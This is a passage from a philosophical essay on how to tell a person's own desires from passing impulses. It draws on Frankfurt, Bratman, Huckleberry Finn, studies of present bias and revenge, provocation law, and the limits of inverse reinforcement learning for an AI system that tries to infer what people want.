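In his later work, Frankfurt relied less on ranking desires. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he argued that people identify by default with most of what goes on in their minds, either with approval or "in weary resignation". They do this so easily that they seldom notice. On this view, it is the exceptions that need explaining, such as reckless impulses and sudden surges of emotion. He compares these to tics and muscle spasms, which happen in a person's body without being things the person does.

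Frankfurt's example is a sudden desire to kill his own son, whom he loves. The desire immediately fills him with revulsion. Firing his pistol would satisfy it, but he denies that he has even a weak reason to fire. Frankfurt says that a desire does not automatically give a person a reason to act: "What it gives him is a problem." The person has to decide whether to give the desire any place among his priorities. The example supports the same conclusion about passing impulses as Watson's squash player. Frankfurt allows that such an impulse can be a symptom and may reveal something important about a person's unconscious. A man who has violent fantasies every week may have good reason to talk to someone about them without having any reason to act on them.

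A person is wholehearted when he acts on the desire he wants to act on and no higher-level desire opposes it. This describes his mind at a single time, so a man could be wholehearted about torture for an hour. Frankfurt's separate notion of caring extends over time. Someone may idly want to flick away a crumb and be quite willing to do it, but he wouldn't mind if the wish vanished. When he cares about something, he wants to go on wanting it, and he tends to renew the desire if it fades. This suggests a test for the insulted man, which is whether he feels relieved as his anger cools or starts replaying the insult to keep the anger going. Replaying it would be some evidence of a settled wish, though people also brood over things they would love to forget.

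Michael Bratman gives time a larger role. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he writes that human beings reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as persisting through long projects. His account of identification relies on self-governing policies, his term for standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. *Self-Governing Policies* (Muckle, 2023) explains that Bratman combines these policies with an account of personal identity in the tradition of John Locke, in which psychological connections make someone the same person over time. Policies help create those connections. If someone decided last year never to answer an insult while angry, and has kept to it, that policy connects his thoughts and actions across the year in a way that a brief wish about his desires would not.

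This gives Bratman an answer to Watson's complaint about extra contenders. A policy, unlike an ordinary desire, organises deliberation across months and years. If the insulted man has a policy of giving no weight to cruelty, the passing impulse does not count as his own. Unlike the 1971 account, Bratman's can also discount the angry request while the man is still angry, because his policy may remain in force even while he ignores it. But he may have no policy about insults, or he may have spent twenty years following a policy of avenging every one, which organises his life very effectively.

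### Harriet's wish, and the same wish reversed

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a woman, Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would say that sabotaging the co-worker on Harriet's behalf would not help her. It is harder to explain why her wish not to have the desire should outrank the desire itself.

Its being a second-order desire can't be the whole explanation. Suppose another Harriet feels sympathy for the co-worker and wishes she didn't, because she has come to think sympathy is for losers. Here too, a second-order desire opposes a first-order one. If order alone decided the matter, helping this Harriet would mean ignoring her sympathy, and few people would be as confident of that as they are about the original case. Some of their confidence in the original case must come from the fact that sadism is bad and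 sympathy is good. That may be an excellent reason to protect the co-worker, but it is a judgment about ethics and the co-worker's interests, and it doesn't settle which desire is Harriet's own.

Harriet's reason for wanting to lose the desire also matters. She might find it unpleasant, like an itch. Satisfying it could then be one way to get rid of it, as Watson noticed about desires in general, and the co-worker's failure might bring her peace. She might be afraid of what people would think if they knew. Or she might care about the co-worker and hate wishing her harm. Her second-order desire directly opposes the co-worker's suffering only in this last case. A system that recorded only that she "wants not to want it" would treat all three cases alike.

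The best case for following Harriet's second-order desire rests on its connections with the rest of her mind. If she values kindness, tries to be fair at work, would be ashamed to have caused the failure, and would gladly lose the sadism if she could, then many of her values and feelings oppose the sadism. This is close to Watson's view, and to Scanlon's suggestion that whether a desire is a person's own may depend on its relation to other desires. The second-order desire is then good evidence of what she values, because people often form such desires by comparing an impulse with everything else they care about. But it is only evidence, and it can mislead. Watson's man who blames the devil for his sexual inclinations also has a firm second-order desire, and he may have it only because of how his parents raised him. Watson warns that a person can be as estranged from the demands of his upbringing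 as from his appetites.

### Huckleberry Finn

The hardest case for all these accounts comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy in the slaveholding American South, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As Jim talks about being nearly free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He believes Jim belongs to a woman who never did Huck any harm, and that helping Jim escape is stealing. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck tries to tell the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

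Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among philosophers in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He describes it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which Huck has many reasons for turning Jim in and only a feeling against it. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who, in Bennett's account, also felt some sympathy for his victims but overrode it on principle. He concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, though he doesn't think sympathy is always right.

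Bennett's argument shows that an impulse can be morally better than a considered judgment, but not that it expresses the person's values better. Nomy Arpaly comes closer to arguing for the second claim in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Over their weeks together, Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he has never put this into words. Arpaly thinks that when Huck can't betray Jim, he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes betrayal wrong. He acts for a good moral reason without recognising it as one, so he deserves credit for what he does.

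One reply is that Huck was lucky. Perhaps he was squeamish, or flustered by the men with guns, and would have failed just as readily at a real duty. This is a fair description of some impulses, but Huck's reluctance grows as he gets to know Jim, and it sharpens when Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had. Squeamishness would not explain that nearly as well as concern for Jim does.

Watson already distinguishes values from attitudes that come only from upbringing, and a defender could say that Huck's belief in slavery is such an attitude. But Watson's examples are people whose upbringing conflicts with their current judgment, such as someone who still feels that divorce is wicked but sees no justification for staying married. Huck's current judgment agrees with his upbringing, and if asked in a cool moment, he would say that returning Jim was right. Watson's definition therefore gives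 the wrong answer about him, unless that moment includes better information and arguments than Huck has ever met. In a 1987 paper, Watson conceded that a person may fully embrace a course of action that he doesn't judge to be best.

Frankfurt's later view fits Huck better than his 1971 paper does. Frankfurt describes a person who thinks an action is "appropriate, or even mandated" and then finds that he can't go through with it. According to Frankfurt, what the person can bring himself to do is limited by what he can't help caring about. People do not choose what they love, and loving someone gives them reasons whether or not they have argued themselves into it. On this reading, Huck learns something about himself when the words won't come. If he can be wrong about what he cares about, his disapproval of a feeling cannot settle whether the feeling is his own.

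Yudkowsky would probably answer that Huck's volition agrees with his impulse. Huck has reflected for only a few minutes, with false beliefs and terrible arguments. If he knew more and thought for longer, he would very likely see that slavery was wrong and be glad that he had lied. This reply is strong, and it means the case counts only against the reflection people actually do. But the order of the steps then matters. If the AI asked Huck early on whether to include his sympathy for Jim, as Yudkowsky's procedure requires, he would say no, because he regards it as a fault. An AI that removed the sympathy at that point might remove what would later have changed his mind. It would do better to leave out a disowned impulse only provisionally, and check whether the person would take it back after learning more.

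The insulted man disowns his impulse as Huck does, so the same check applies to him. His flash of cruelty might express something he values but hasn't admitted, though nothing in the ordinary version of the story supports this. He hasn't had the impulse before, it doesn't grow as he learns about the stranger, and nothing else he does fits with wanting people tortured. A system that observed only the moment of the insult would miss this evidence, which comes from the rest of his life.

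### The sense of a true desire

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks much of this discussion relies on a misleading picture of the mind. His essay *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (last revised July 2026) argues that the brain builds a simplified model of itself, much as it builds models of other things. This self-model usually includes an inner agent, which he calls the Active Self, that seems to be the ultimate source of a person's decisions. People call a desire "true" when it seems to come from this agent, and call it an urge when it seems to push against the agent from outside. According to Byrnes, nothing in the brain corresponds to the Active Self.

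He replaces it with thoughts and their valence, meaning roughly how motivating or demotivating a thought is. In the example, a man lying in bed says he wants to get up but can't, because the pillow is so soft. Thoughts about himself getting up and thoughts about the feel of the pillow both have positive valence for him, and both influence what he does. Only the first kind is self-reflective, because in it he pictures himself doing something. The self-model therefore attributes getting up to the Active Self and treats the pull of the pillow as an outside force.

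On this account, the unwilling addict's craving does seem to him like a force other than his own, but that is a poor guide to how it works. Byrnes makes the same point with hunger. Someone who learns that he wants food because the hormone ghrelin is acting on cells in his hypothalamus may feel that he doesn't really want it. But Byrnes thinks the desire for honour or justice depends on other cells in the hypothalamus, perhaps a centimetre or two away, which work in a fundamentally similar way.

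Frankfurt could accept the biology, because he held that a desire can have causes outside a person's control and still be his own, depending on what he does with it now. The more serious difficulty is that the feeling that a desire is "really me" may not show what a person values. If the feeling depends on whether the thought includes a picture of himself, it shows what he likes to picture himself doing, which is useful to know but not the same thing. Peeters's student likes to picture himself congratulating his rival. Huck can't bear to picture himself as someone who helps slaves escape, so his sympathy for Jim feels like a lapse.

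Desires and urges could still differ if Byrnes is right. He says that intuitions of this kind usually point at something real, and the two patterns in the man in bed do differ. Thoughts about himself getting up can lead him to plan, make promises and set an alarm. If Byrnes is right, Bratman's account is weakened least, because a policy can organise a person's life without any inner agent behind it. Watson's account holds to the extent that some motives are more closely connected than others to a person's long-term aims and judgments. Accounts that treat the experience of ownership as decisive are weakened most.

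In the passing impulse, the thought of the stranger in pain may have positive valence for the insulted man for a few seconds, while the thought "I am having a man tortured" repels him. In the angry request, the thought of himself getting even is attractive too, so the request feels entirely like his own. If a system trying to help him asks whether he really wants it, he will say yes, which correctly reports his feelings. The system could learn more by asking whether he would mind if the anger faded, what he has done after other insults, and whether he has ever made a rule for himself about such moments.

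## How anger and nearness in time change what people want

A furious man has to imagine being calm to say whether he would mind his anger fading. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein argued in the 1990s that people are bad at this kind of imagining. He calls hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue visceral states. They change what people want a great deal, and they can come and go within minutes. The online entry *hot cold empathy gap* adds anger and pain. When people predict what they will want in a different state, they rely too heavily on what they want now. Loewenstein compares this to the difficulty of understanding somebody else's feelings, which is why it is called the "hot-cold empathy gap".

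People make the error in both directions. Someone in a cold state after a huge dinner says he will skip breakfast, but the next morning he eats as much as ever. A hungry shopper, in a hot state, buys food he won't want once he has eaten. The angry request resembles the shopper's mistake because the man is choosing in anger something he will mostly have to live with when calm.

### Choosing a snack a week ahead

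Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested both directions on 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered in a week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most of them were hungry. Each person also knew which of these times the snack would arrive, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the percentage of each group that picked an unhealthy snack.

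| | Snack arrives late in the afternoon | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People did allow for their future hunger, since both groups picked more unhealthy snacks for an afternoon when they would be hungry. But being hungry while choosing also raised the share of unhealthy choices, by 22 percentage points in one column and 16 in the other, even though that hunger would be gone by the evening and the snack was a week away.

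Read and van Leeuwen assume that a decision with delayed consequences should be judged by the preferences the person will have when those consequences arrive. This gives a reason to discount the angry request without claiming that calm people are wiser. The man might enjoy the torture while he is still furious, but the memory of it, the guilt and perhaps a trial would come later.

People also misjudge their wants in a cold state. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. If anger works the same way, the insulted man will underestimate when calm how much he would care about getting even when angry. Watson's "cool and non-self-deceptive moment" is therefore not an especially accurate guide to what a person wants when angry,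 though it may be a good guide to what he wants the rest of the time.

Other evidence comes from drug craving. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* (2021) measured the choices of people with opioid use disorder shortly after they took their medication and again about a day later. The same person valued drugs more highly when their craving was stronger. Anger seems likely to distort predictions in a similar way, but the snack and opioid experiments didn't involve anger, so they can't show by how much.

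### Present bias

A week after the first visit, Read and van Leeuwen returned with the snacks and let everyone choose again. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2014) reports that the share choosing something unhealthy rose from 50.5% to 83%. Of those who switched, 93% chose a less healthy snack. The snacks were now available immediately, but people had learned nothing new about them.

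Economists call this pattern dynamic inconsistency, and many of them explain it by present bias, an extra weight that people give to whatever happens now. A common formula for it, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where U is the value of an option as the person sees it now, u₀ is what it gives him immediately, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what it gives him in later periods. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which shrinks value a little more with each period of delay. The factor β is the present bias. It shrinks everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion, however long the delay.

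Suppose that revenge is worth 10 to a man on the day he takes it and costs him 15 the day after. Let β be 0.6, with no other discounting (δ = 1). In the moment, only the cost lies in the future:

10 − (0.6 × 15) = 10 − 9 = +1

Judged the day before, the pleasure and the cost both lie in the future:

(0.6 × 10) − (0.6 × 15) = 6 − 9 = −3

So on Monday he would decide not to take revenge on Tuesday, but when Tuesday came he would take it, even though he had correctly foreseen both the pleasure and the cost. With these values, he changes his mind whenever β is below two-thirds, while a man with a weaker present bias would refuse on both days.

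The example doesn't depend on anger. If anger doubled what revenge is worth to him, from 10 to 20, revenge would score 20 − 9 = +11 in the moment. If he foresaw the anger a day ahead and accepted the new value, revenge would score 12 − 9 = +3, so he would favour it on both days. If he still rejects it when he is calm, he must be objecting to the 20, because he doesn't think revenge is worth that much, however it feels at the time. We can't use the formula to settle whether he is right, because it takes the values as given. An insult can combine both problems, since the anger raises the value of revenge and the stranger is standing right there.

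In this formula, present bias is a single step between now and later. *Pleasure and Aversion* (Ainslie, 2009) uses a smooth curve instead. A reward's present value is its immediate value divided by 1 + (k × delay), where k measures impatience. In controlled experiments, this curve fits the choices of people and animals better than the steady exponential discounting that economists traditionally assume. It implies that as a smaller, earlier reward gets close, someone can temporarily prefer it to a larger, later one. Ainslie thinks such preferences can last from a fraction of a second to years. If so, no particular length of time separates an impulse from a lasting want.

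Sadoff and colleagues point out weaknesses in the Amsterdam study. The experimenters told people that they had no record of the earlier choices, which may have encouraged switching, and the people still at their desks late in the afternoon may have been unusually open to temptation. Sadoff and colleagues also cite the loss of 20% of the sample, but this is less worrying than it sounds, because Read and van Leeuwen had recruited 60 people per group, stopped searching hard once they had found 50, and traced all but 14 people.

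Sadoff and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 218 customers of a small grocery store in Chicago and found a weaker effect. Each customer spent a $10 budget on food for delivery a week later, choosing from ten kinds of fruit and vegetables and ten packaged snacks. The delivery person then unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges. Only 46 customers (21%) changed the balance of healthy and unhealthy food, but 44 of them made it less healthy. Groceries may be less tempting than a snack at work because people don't necessarily eat them straight away.

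Before the second delivery, the customers could commit to their advance choices by asking the driver not to bring the extra items. A third of them did, but only 9 of the 46 who had switched did so, compared with 64 of the 172 who hadn't. A system could similarly ask the insulted man, when he is calm, whether he wants it to ignore violent requests he makes in anger. If he said yes, it could rely on his own instruction. If he said no, or never thought about it, that would not show that he stands by what he says in a rage, since the people who most need such a rule may be the least likely to ask for one.

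### How common violent thoughts are

In *Homicidal Fantasies*, Kenrick and Sheets (1993) asked undergraduates whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone. In the first of two studies, 73% of the men and 66% of the women recalled at least one such fantasy. In the second, the figures were 79% and 58%.

In a study of 1,465 young people in Zurich, a team led by the criminologist Manuel Eisner asked whether they had imagined killing someone they knew in the previous 30 days. According to the University of Cambridge, about 25% of the boys and 13% of the girls had done so at 17. At 20, the figures were 14% and 5.5%. A machine like the Krell's, which acted on every such thought, would have killed someone within those 30 days on behalf of nearly one in five of the 17-year-olds.

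Violent fantasies of all kinds, including hitting or humiliating someone, were more common among people who had been mistreated. A 17-year-old boy who reported no mistreatment in the past year had a 56% chance of a violent fantasy in the past month, and one who reported ten kinds had a 97% chance. For girls, the figures were 23% and 73%. Money troubles and parents' separation made no significant difference. The fantasies seem to be a response to harm from other people more than to misfortune in general, which fits Watson's remark that resentment involves a belief and some sort of valuation.

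Most people who want revenge don't take it. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes* (2025), a review of research on crime victims, cites a study of students in which 64% had wanted revenge, 19% had acted on the wish, and 1.6% had used physical violence. Some of those who held back may have feared the police or lacked an opportunity, rather than disowned the wish. An AI that carried out people's wishes would remove both obstacles, so a person's past restraint is weaker evidence of what he wants than it seems.

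A single violent thought may pass in seconds, but the tendency to have such thoughts lasts longer. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, followed the Zurich group to the age of 24. Violent thoughts became less common, but people who had more of them than their peers at 17 also tended to have more at 20. The standardised coefficient was 0.51 between 17 and 20 and 0.48 between 20 and 24, which is moderate stability.

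Anger can also last overnight. In *The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors*, researchers repeatedly questioned adolescent boys in daily life. Anger on one day predicted aggressive thoughts the next day, and aggressive thoughts predicted verbal aggression at the next measurement. A man who still pictures the stranger in pain the next morning may not have reflected on his wish and decided to keep it.

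### Whether revenge brings satisfaction

People who want revenge often expect it to make them feel better. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, tested this with 48 students who played an investment game for small sums of money. Each student believed that the other three players were fellow students, but a computer controlled those players' moves. The group did best if everyone invested, but any one player could gain by holding back. One simulated player urged the others to cooperate and then stopped contributing. She finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51.

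Afterwards, one group could pay to punish her, and every 5 cents they spent cost her 15. A second group never heard of this option. A third group imagined having it and predicted how they would feel. The experimenters excluded three students who had been free riders themselves, which left 15 members in each group.

Fourteen of the 15 who could punish did so. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group's mood averaged 3.52, compared with 4.79 in the group without the option. People who only imagined punishing the free rider had predicted 4.53. Ten minutes after the game, the punishing group was also thinking about her more than the other group was (4.33 against 2.67). Yet everyone in the punishing group believed they would have felt worse without the chance to punish her.

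In a second study, 98 students read about the game and predicted their mood. Their predicted mood ratings averaged 2.36 with no punishment, 4.33 if they punished the free rider themselves, and 4.76 if another player did it. A third study tested these predictions on 75 students who played the game. The punishing group again felt worse than the no-punishment group, averaging 3.74 against 4.58. Students who watched another player punish the free rider averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the no-punishment group.

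These results are limited because the groups were small, the offence cost people a few dollars, and the researchers followed their moods for ten minutes. The students in the comparison group also didn't know that punishment was possible, so they had not decided against it. Merely being offered the choice might have kept the others thinking about the free rider. Carlsmith and colleagues believe this continued thinking explains part of the bad mood, but their statistical tests of that explanation were only marginally significant.

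Later studies found that revenge has mixed emotional effects. The experiments in *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* measured feelings indirectly, because people may not report their reactions accurately. Participants punished someone with bursts of noise. Those who sought revenge reacted more positively after punishing the person who had provoked them than after punishing someone else, but in the second experiment, punishing anybody produced less positive reactions than punishing nobody. WashU's *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms* describes how Eadeh and colleagues had people read a passage about revenge. Reading it worsened their mood, as in earlier studies, but also produced some positive feelings. The most likely interpretation is that revenge gives some people brief pleasure but leaves many of them feeling worse overall.

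The insulted man's desire may therefore rest on a factual mistake. If he wants the stranger tortured because he expects to feel better, then asking what he would want if he "knew more" could remove the request without anyone having to calm him down. But he may want it because he thinks the stranger deserves it. Carlsmith and colleagues note that people judging wrongs done to others mostly want offenders to get what they deserve, while victims may also want to repair their own mood. Telling him that revenge will disappoint him addresses only the wish for a better mood. If a machine acted on a passing thought he never voiced, he would be closer to the students who watched, who gained nothing measurable.

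### Several valuations in one brain

These reversals may occur partly because the brain values things in more than one way. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes two kinds of valuation. *Model-free* valuation gives an action more value if reward has followed it before, and applies that value even where the situation has changed. *Model-based* valuation represents the outcomes an action would lead to and uses them to value the action, which takes much more computation. If shouting has often made people back down, a man may feel drawn to shout at his employer. A model-based valuation would take into account that this time he will lose his job.

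Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people choose inconsistently because these processes compete. The model-based process might contain a "hidden" utility function, a consistent ranking of outcomes that a person's behaviour only partly expresses. Researchers might then use this process alone to work out what someone wants, and treat the influence of the others as interference.

There is fairly good evidence for several processes, but it doesn't show which of them represents the person. The demand for torture isn't obviously model-free, because the man pictures an outcome, the stranger in pain, and wants it. If his wish is settled, he could spend months planning the torture, which would make the desire strongly model-based. Conversely, someone who has trained himself for years to walk away from insults may now do so out of habit, and he would readily call that habit his own.

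Muehlhauser and Helm prefer the model-based process because they think people would "reflectively endorse" it if they understood their brains better. This may be true of most people, but it makes endorsement the test. A brain scan could then help trace where a desire came from, but the person would still have to say whether he accepts it. Ainslie rejects the usual division between reason and passion. He thinks all motives compete in a single internal marketplace, and the short-term ones win when their rewards are close in time.

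### The objection to an inner rational agent

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject the idea of a hidden ranking. They criticise behavioural economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors, correct for them, and take the result to be what the person really wants. They argue that this method models a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how attention, mood and the arrangement of options affect choices, but they have found no such agent, and no reason to expect its preferences to be consistent if it existed.

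The objection applies even to someone who reasons perfectly. A customer in a cafeteria might want cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. He may know everything relevant about both and make no mistake in his reasoning, so there would be nothing to correct, and his wants would still depend on the display. Similarly, the insulted man might want one thing while angry in the evening and another once calm in the morning, even if he were well informed and all his errors were corrected.

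Muehlhauser and Helm recount an experiment that supports this worry. Researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked the men to explain their choices. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. If people can so easily give reasons for a preference they never had, their explanations are poor evidence of a stable underlying ranking.

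One reply is that correcting a preference doesn't require an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues along these lines in *On the Econ Within* (2016). Fred's choice of box A rested on a false belief, and anyone can see what he would choose without it. The students who punished the free rider in the hope of feeling better made a similar mistake. We can correct both mistakes without assuming that these people have consistent preferences about everything else.

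Another reply is that extrapolation predicts what a changed person would choose, which need not be something already stored in his head. Yudkowsky's measures of muddle and spread already allow for people without a clear volition, and the cafeteria customer may not have one about cake and fruit. This reply works, but if there is no hidden ranking, the result depends partly on which changes the designers chose, and they can't defend those changes by saying that the changes only revealed a ranking he already had.

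Sugden's alternative is to value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, without judging which of their wants are the real ones. This rule is attractive in a cafeteria, where a customer who regrets the cake can have fruit tomorrow. Torture is different, because granting the man's wish in the evening makes it impossible to give him what he will want in the morning. Even someone who gave his angry and calm wishes equal weight would have a reason to wait, because refusing in the evening leaves both options open.

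### The heat of passion in law

Courts already treat anger differently from settled intent, without looking for a rational agent inside the defendant. Under the common-law doctrine of provocation, an intentional killing is voluntary manslaughter instead of murder if the killer acted on adequate provocation, in the sudden heat of passion, and before a reasonable time to cool off had passed. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, has a broader version covering emotional disturbance with a "reasonable explanation or excuse".

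Mendlow (2014), in *What Temptation Could Not Be*, sets out two theories of why killing in anger should be a lesser crime. On the *volitional* theory, a furious person finds it much harder to control himself, so he is less to blame than someone who kills calmly. He is still guilty of a serious crime because he could have controlled himself. On the *evaluative* theory, the killer is less to blame because his anger was partly justified. Kahan and Nussbaum, two defenders of this view, imagine a woman who kills a man after discovering that he has sexually abused her young daughter. Her anger is only partly justified because, although she rightly values what he attacked, she values it too far above his life.

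The theories suggest different ways to treat an angry request. If the volitional theory is right, the man's anger is a reason to doubt that he would still ask for torture if he had more self-command, one of Arbital's conditions. If the evaluative theory is right, a system should act only on the justified part of his anger, which might support an apology but nothing close to torture. Some judges have insisted on this kind of moral limit. The Michigan Supreme Court reasoned in 1862 that if intense passion alone were enough for leniency, a bad man who had indulged his temper for years could receive it when better men could not.

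Mendlow observes that provoked killers typically act against their own better judgment and rarely come to think killing is permissible. If the insulted man is like them, part of him still rejects the torture while he asks for it, and a system could look for that judgment without waiting until morning. But some angry people do change their minds for an hour, and during that hour the system would have no better judgment to find.

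The analogy has limits, because a court decides how much to blame someone after the harm, whereas a system decides whether to do the harm at all. Even with mitigation, the killing is still the defendant's own act, and he usually goes to prison for it. The doctrine therefore supports giving the angry request less weight than a considered instruction, but not treating it as if someone else had made it. A defendant who kills after the cooling time has passed loses the defence, even if he spent that time brooding and never reconsidered.

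## Why choices alone do not reveal which desires are impulses

A system that learns from behaviour often has only a record of what people did, without the testimony about feelings that a court can hear from a defendant and witnesses. The standard way to infer what people want from such a record is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

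The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) credits inverse reinforcement learning to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. The method is useful when nobody can write down the reward, as with a robot that has to scramble an egg. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended using these estimates were 16–24% better by the researchers' measure. The method suits this problem because people mostly choose routes for reasons they would stand by.

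### Three retaliations in ten insults

The method needs a rule that connects wants to choices. Most researchers assume that people usually pick what they value most but sometimes pick something else, and that they do this less often when the difference in value is large. The usual formula is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

P(a) = e^(αU(a)) / Σ e^(αU(b))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing action a, U(a) is its value to the person, and the sum covers every available action b. The number α measures rationality. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

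Suppose strangers insult a man on ten occasions, and he retaliates three times. With only two options, retaliation and restraint, the rule reduces to

α × (U(retaliate) − U(restrain)) = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

With α = 1, retaliation is worth 0.85 less to him than restraint. With α = 2 the gap is about 0.42, and with α = 0.1 it is about 8.5, so his choices don't show whether he is fairly rational with a weak preference or very erratic with a strong one. But for any given α, he prefers restraint by the same amount at each insult, and the three retaliations are chance departures from that preference.

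Now suppose that only three of the ten insults made him angry, and that he always retaliates when angry and never when calm. This model also predicts three retaliations in ten. Suppose too that each insult has an independent 30% chance of making him angry and that the system can't detect his anger. Both models then give any particular sequence of three retaliations and seven non-retaliations the same probability, about 0.2%, and the system could not tell them apart even after observing a thousand more insults.

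A system that could hear the anger in his voice would do better, because it would notice that anger and retaliation always coincide. It could then reject the idea of random lapses, but it still wouldn't know whether the anger shows what he wants or stops him doing what he wants. At least four accounts fit the original record:

| Account | What he wants | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Restraint, by the same margin every time | Three random lapses |
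| Mood | Retaliation when angry, restraint when calm | Nothing |
| Lost control | Restraint every time | Anger overrides him three times |
| Timidity | Retaliation every time | Fear holds him back seven times |

The next time he is angry, a system will help him retaliate if it uses the mood account, or hold back if it uses the lost-control account.

Economists and computer scientists interpret the softmax rule differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive it by assuming people never make mistakes. Each option's value includes a temporary component that the person knows about and the observer doesn't, so the choices look random only to the observer. On this interpretation, the man wanted to retaliate on all three occasions, for reasons nobody else could see. Researchers who treat the randomness as error would say that he slipped. Both groups can use the same formula and get the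 same estimate of 0.85 while disagreeing about whether he did what he wanted.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how general this problem is. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner represents all the person's rationality and irrationality, and it turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out which combination of planner and reward function produced it.

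If we assume nothing about how a person plans, their choices are compatible with any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. A system that acts on its best guess about what the person wants therefore has no guarantee of doing tolerably well. Whatever policy it follows, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

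Strange planners look like something a preference for simple explanations should remove. Scientists constantly choose simple theories over contrived ones that fit the same data, and Armstrong and Mindermann expected readers to suggest this. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then gave three combinations that no sensible person would accept, and proved that all of them are among the simplest that fit:

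- *Perfectly rational.* The reward is 1 for whatever the man actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the highest reward. He wanted all three retaliations and all seven restraints.
- *Perfectly anti-rational.* The reward is the negative of that one, and he always takes the action with the lowest reward. He did the thing he least wanted on all ten occasions.
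- *No values.* The reward is 0 for everything, and he simply behaves as he does. The retaliations are like a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer.

These combinations are simple because a program can build each of them from a description of the man's behaviour and a few short instructions. No combination that fits his behaviour can be much simpler, because it must contain enough information to generate that behaviour.

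Even if someone found the right planner and reward for the man, reversing the sign of both would give another account that predicts the same actions and has almost the same complexity. The man values restraint and sometimes fails at it in the first account, while in the second he hates restraint and is bad at avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. Such an account has to specify the size of every bias, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even with the order in which someone hears the questions. These arguments seem plausible, but the main result hardly needs them, because a sensible account that was as simple as the absurd ones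 would only tie with them.

### What breaks the tie

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour can't help, and an observer who knew less would only be worse off. It also allows every possible planner, uses behaviour as the only evidence, and requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The useful ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion are to restrict the planners or to use other evidence.

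People judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must somehow restrict which planners they consider. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs people rely on to do this *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which values are likely. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. For example, assuming that people act roughly in line with their values would rule out the anti-rational man but not the perfectly rational one.

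Suppose the man apologises the morning after each retaliation. An apology is also behaviour, so it is consistent with the account on which he is perfectly rational and simply wanted to retaliate in the evening and apologise in the morning. Most people would instead take the apologies as good evidence that he had lost control. That inference requires assuming that what someone says about an act afterwards is evidence of what he wanted all along. The assumption is reasonable, and people make it so habitually that they may not notice it.

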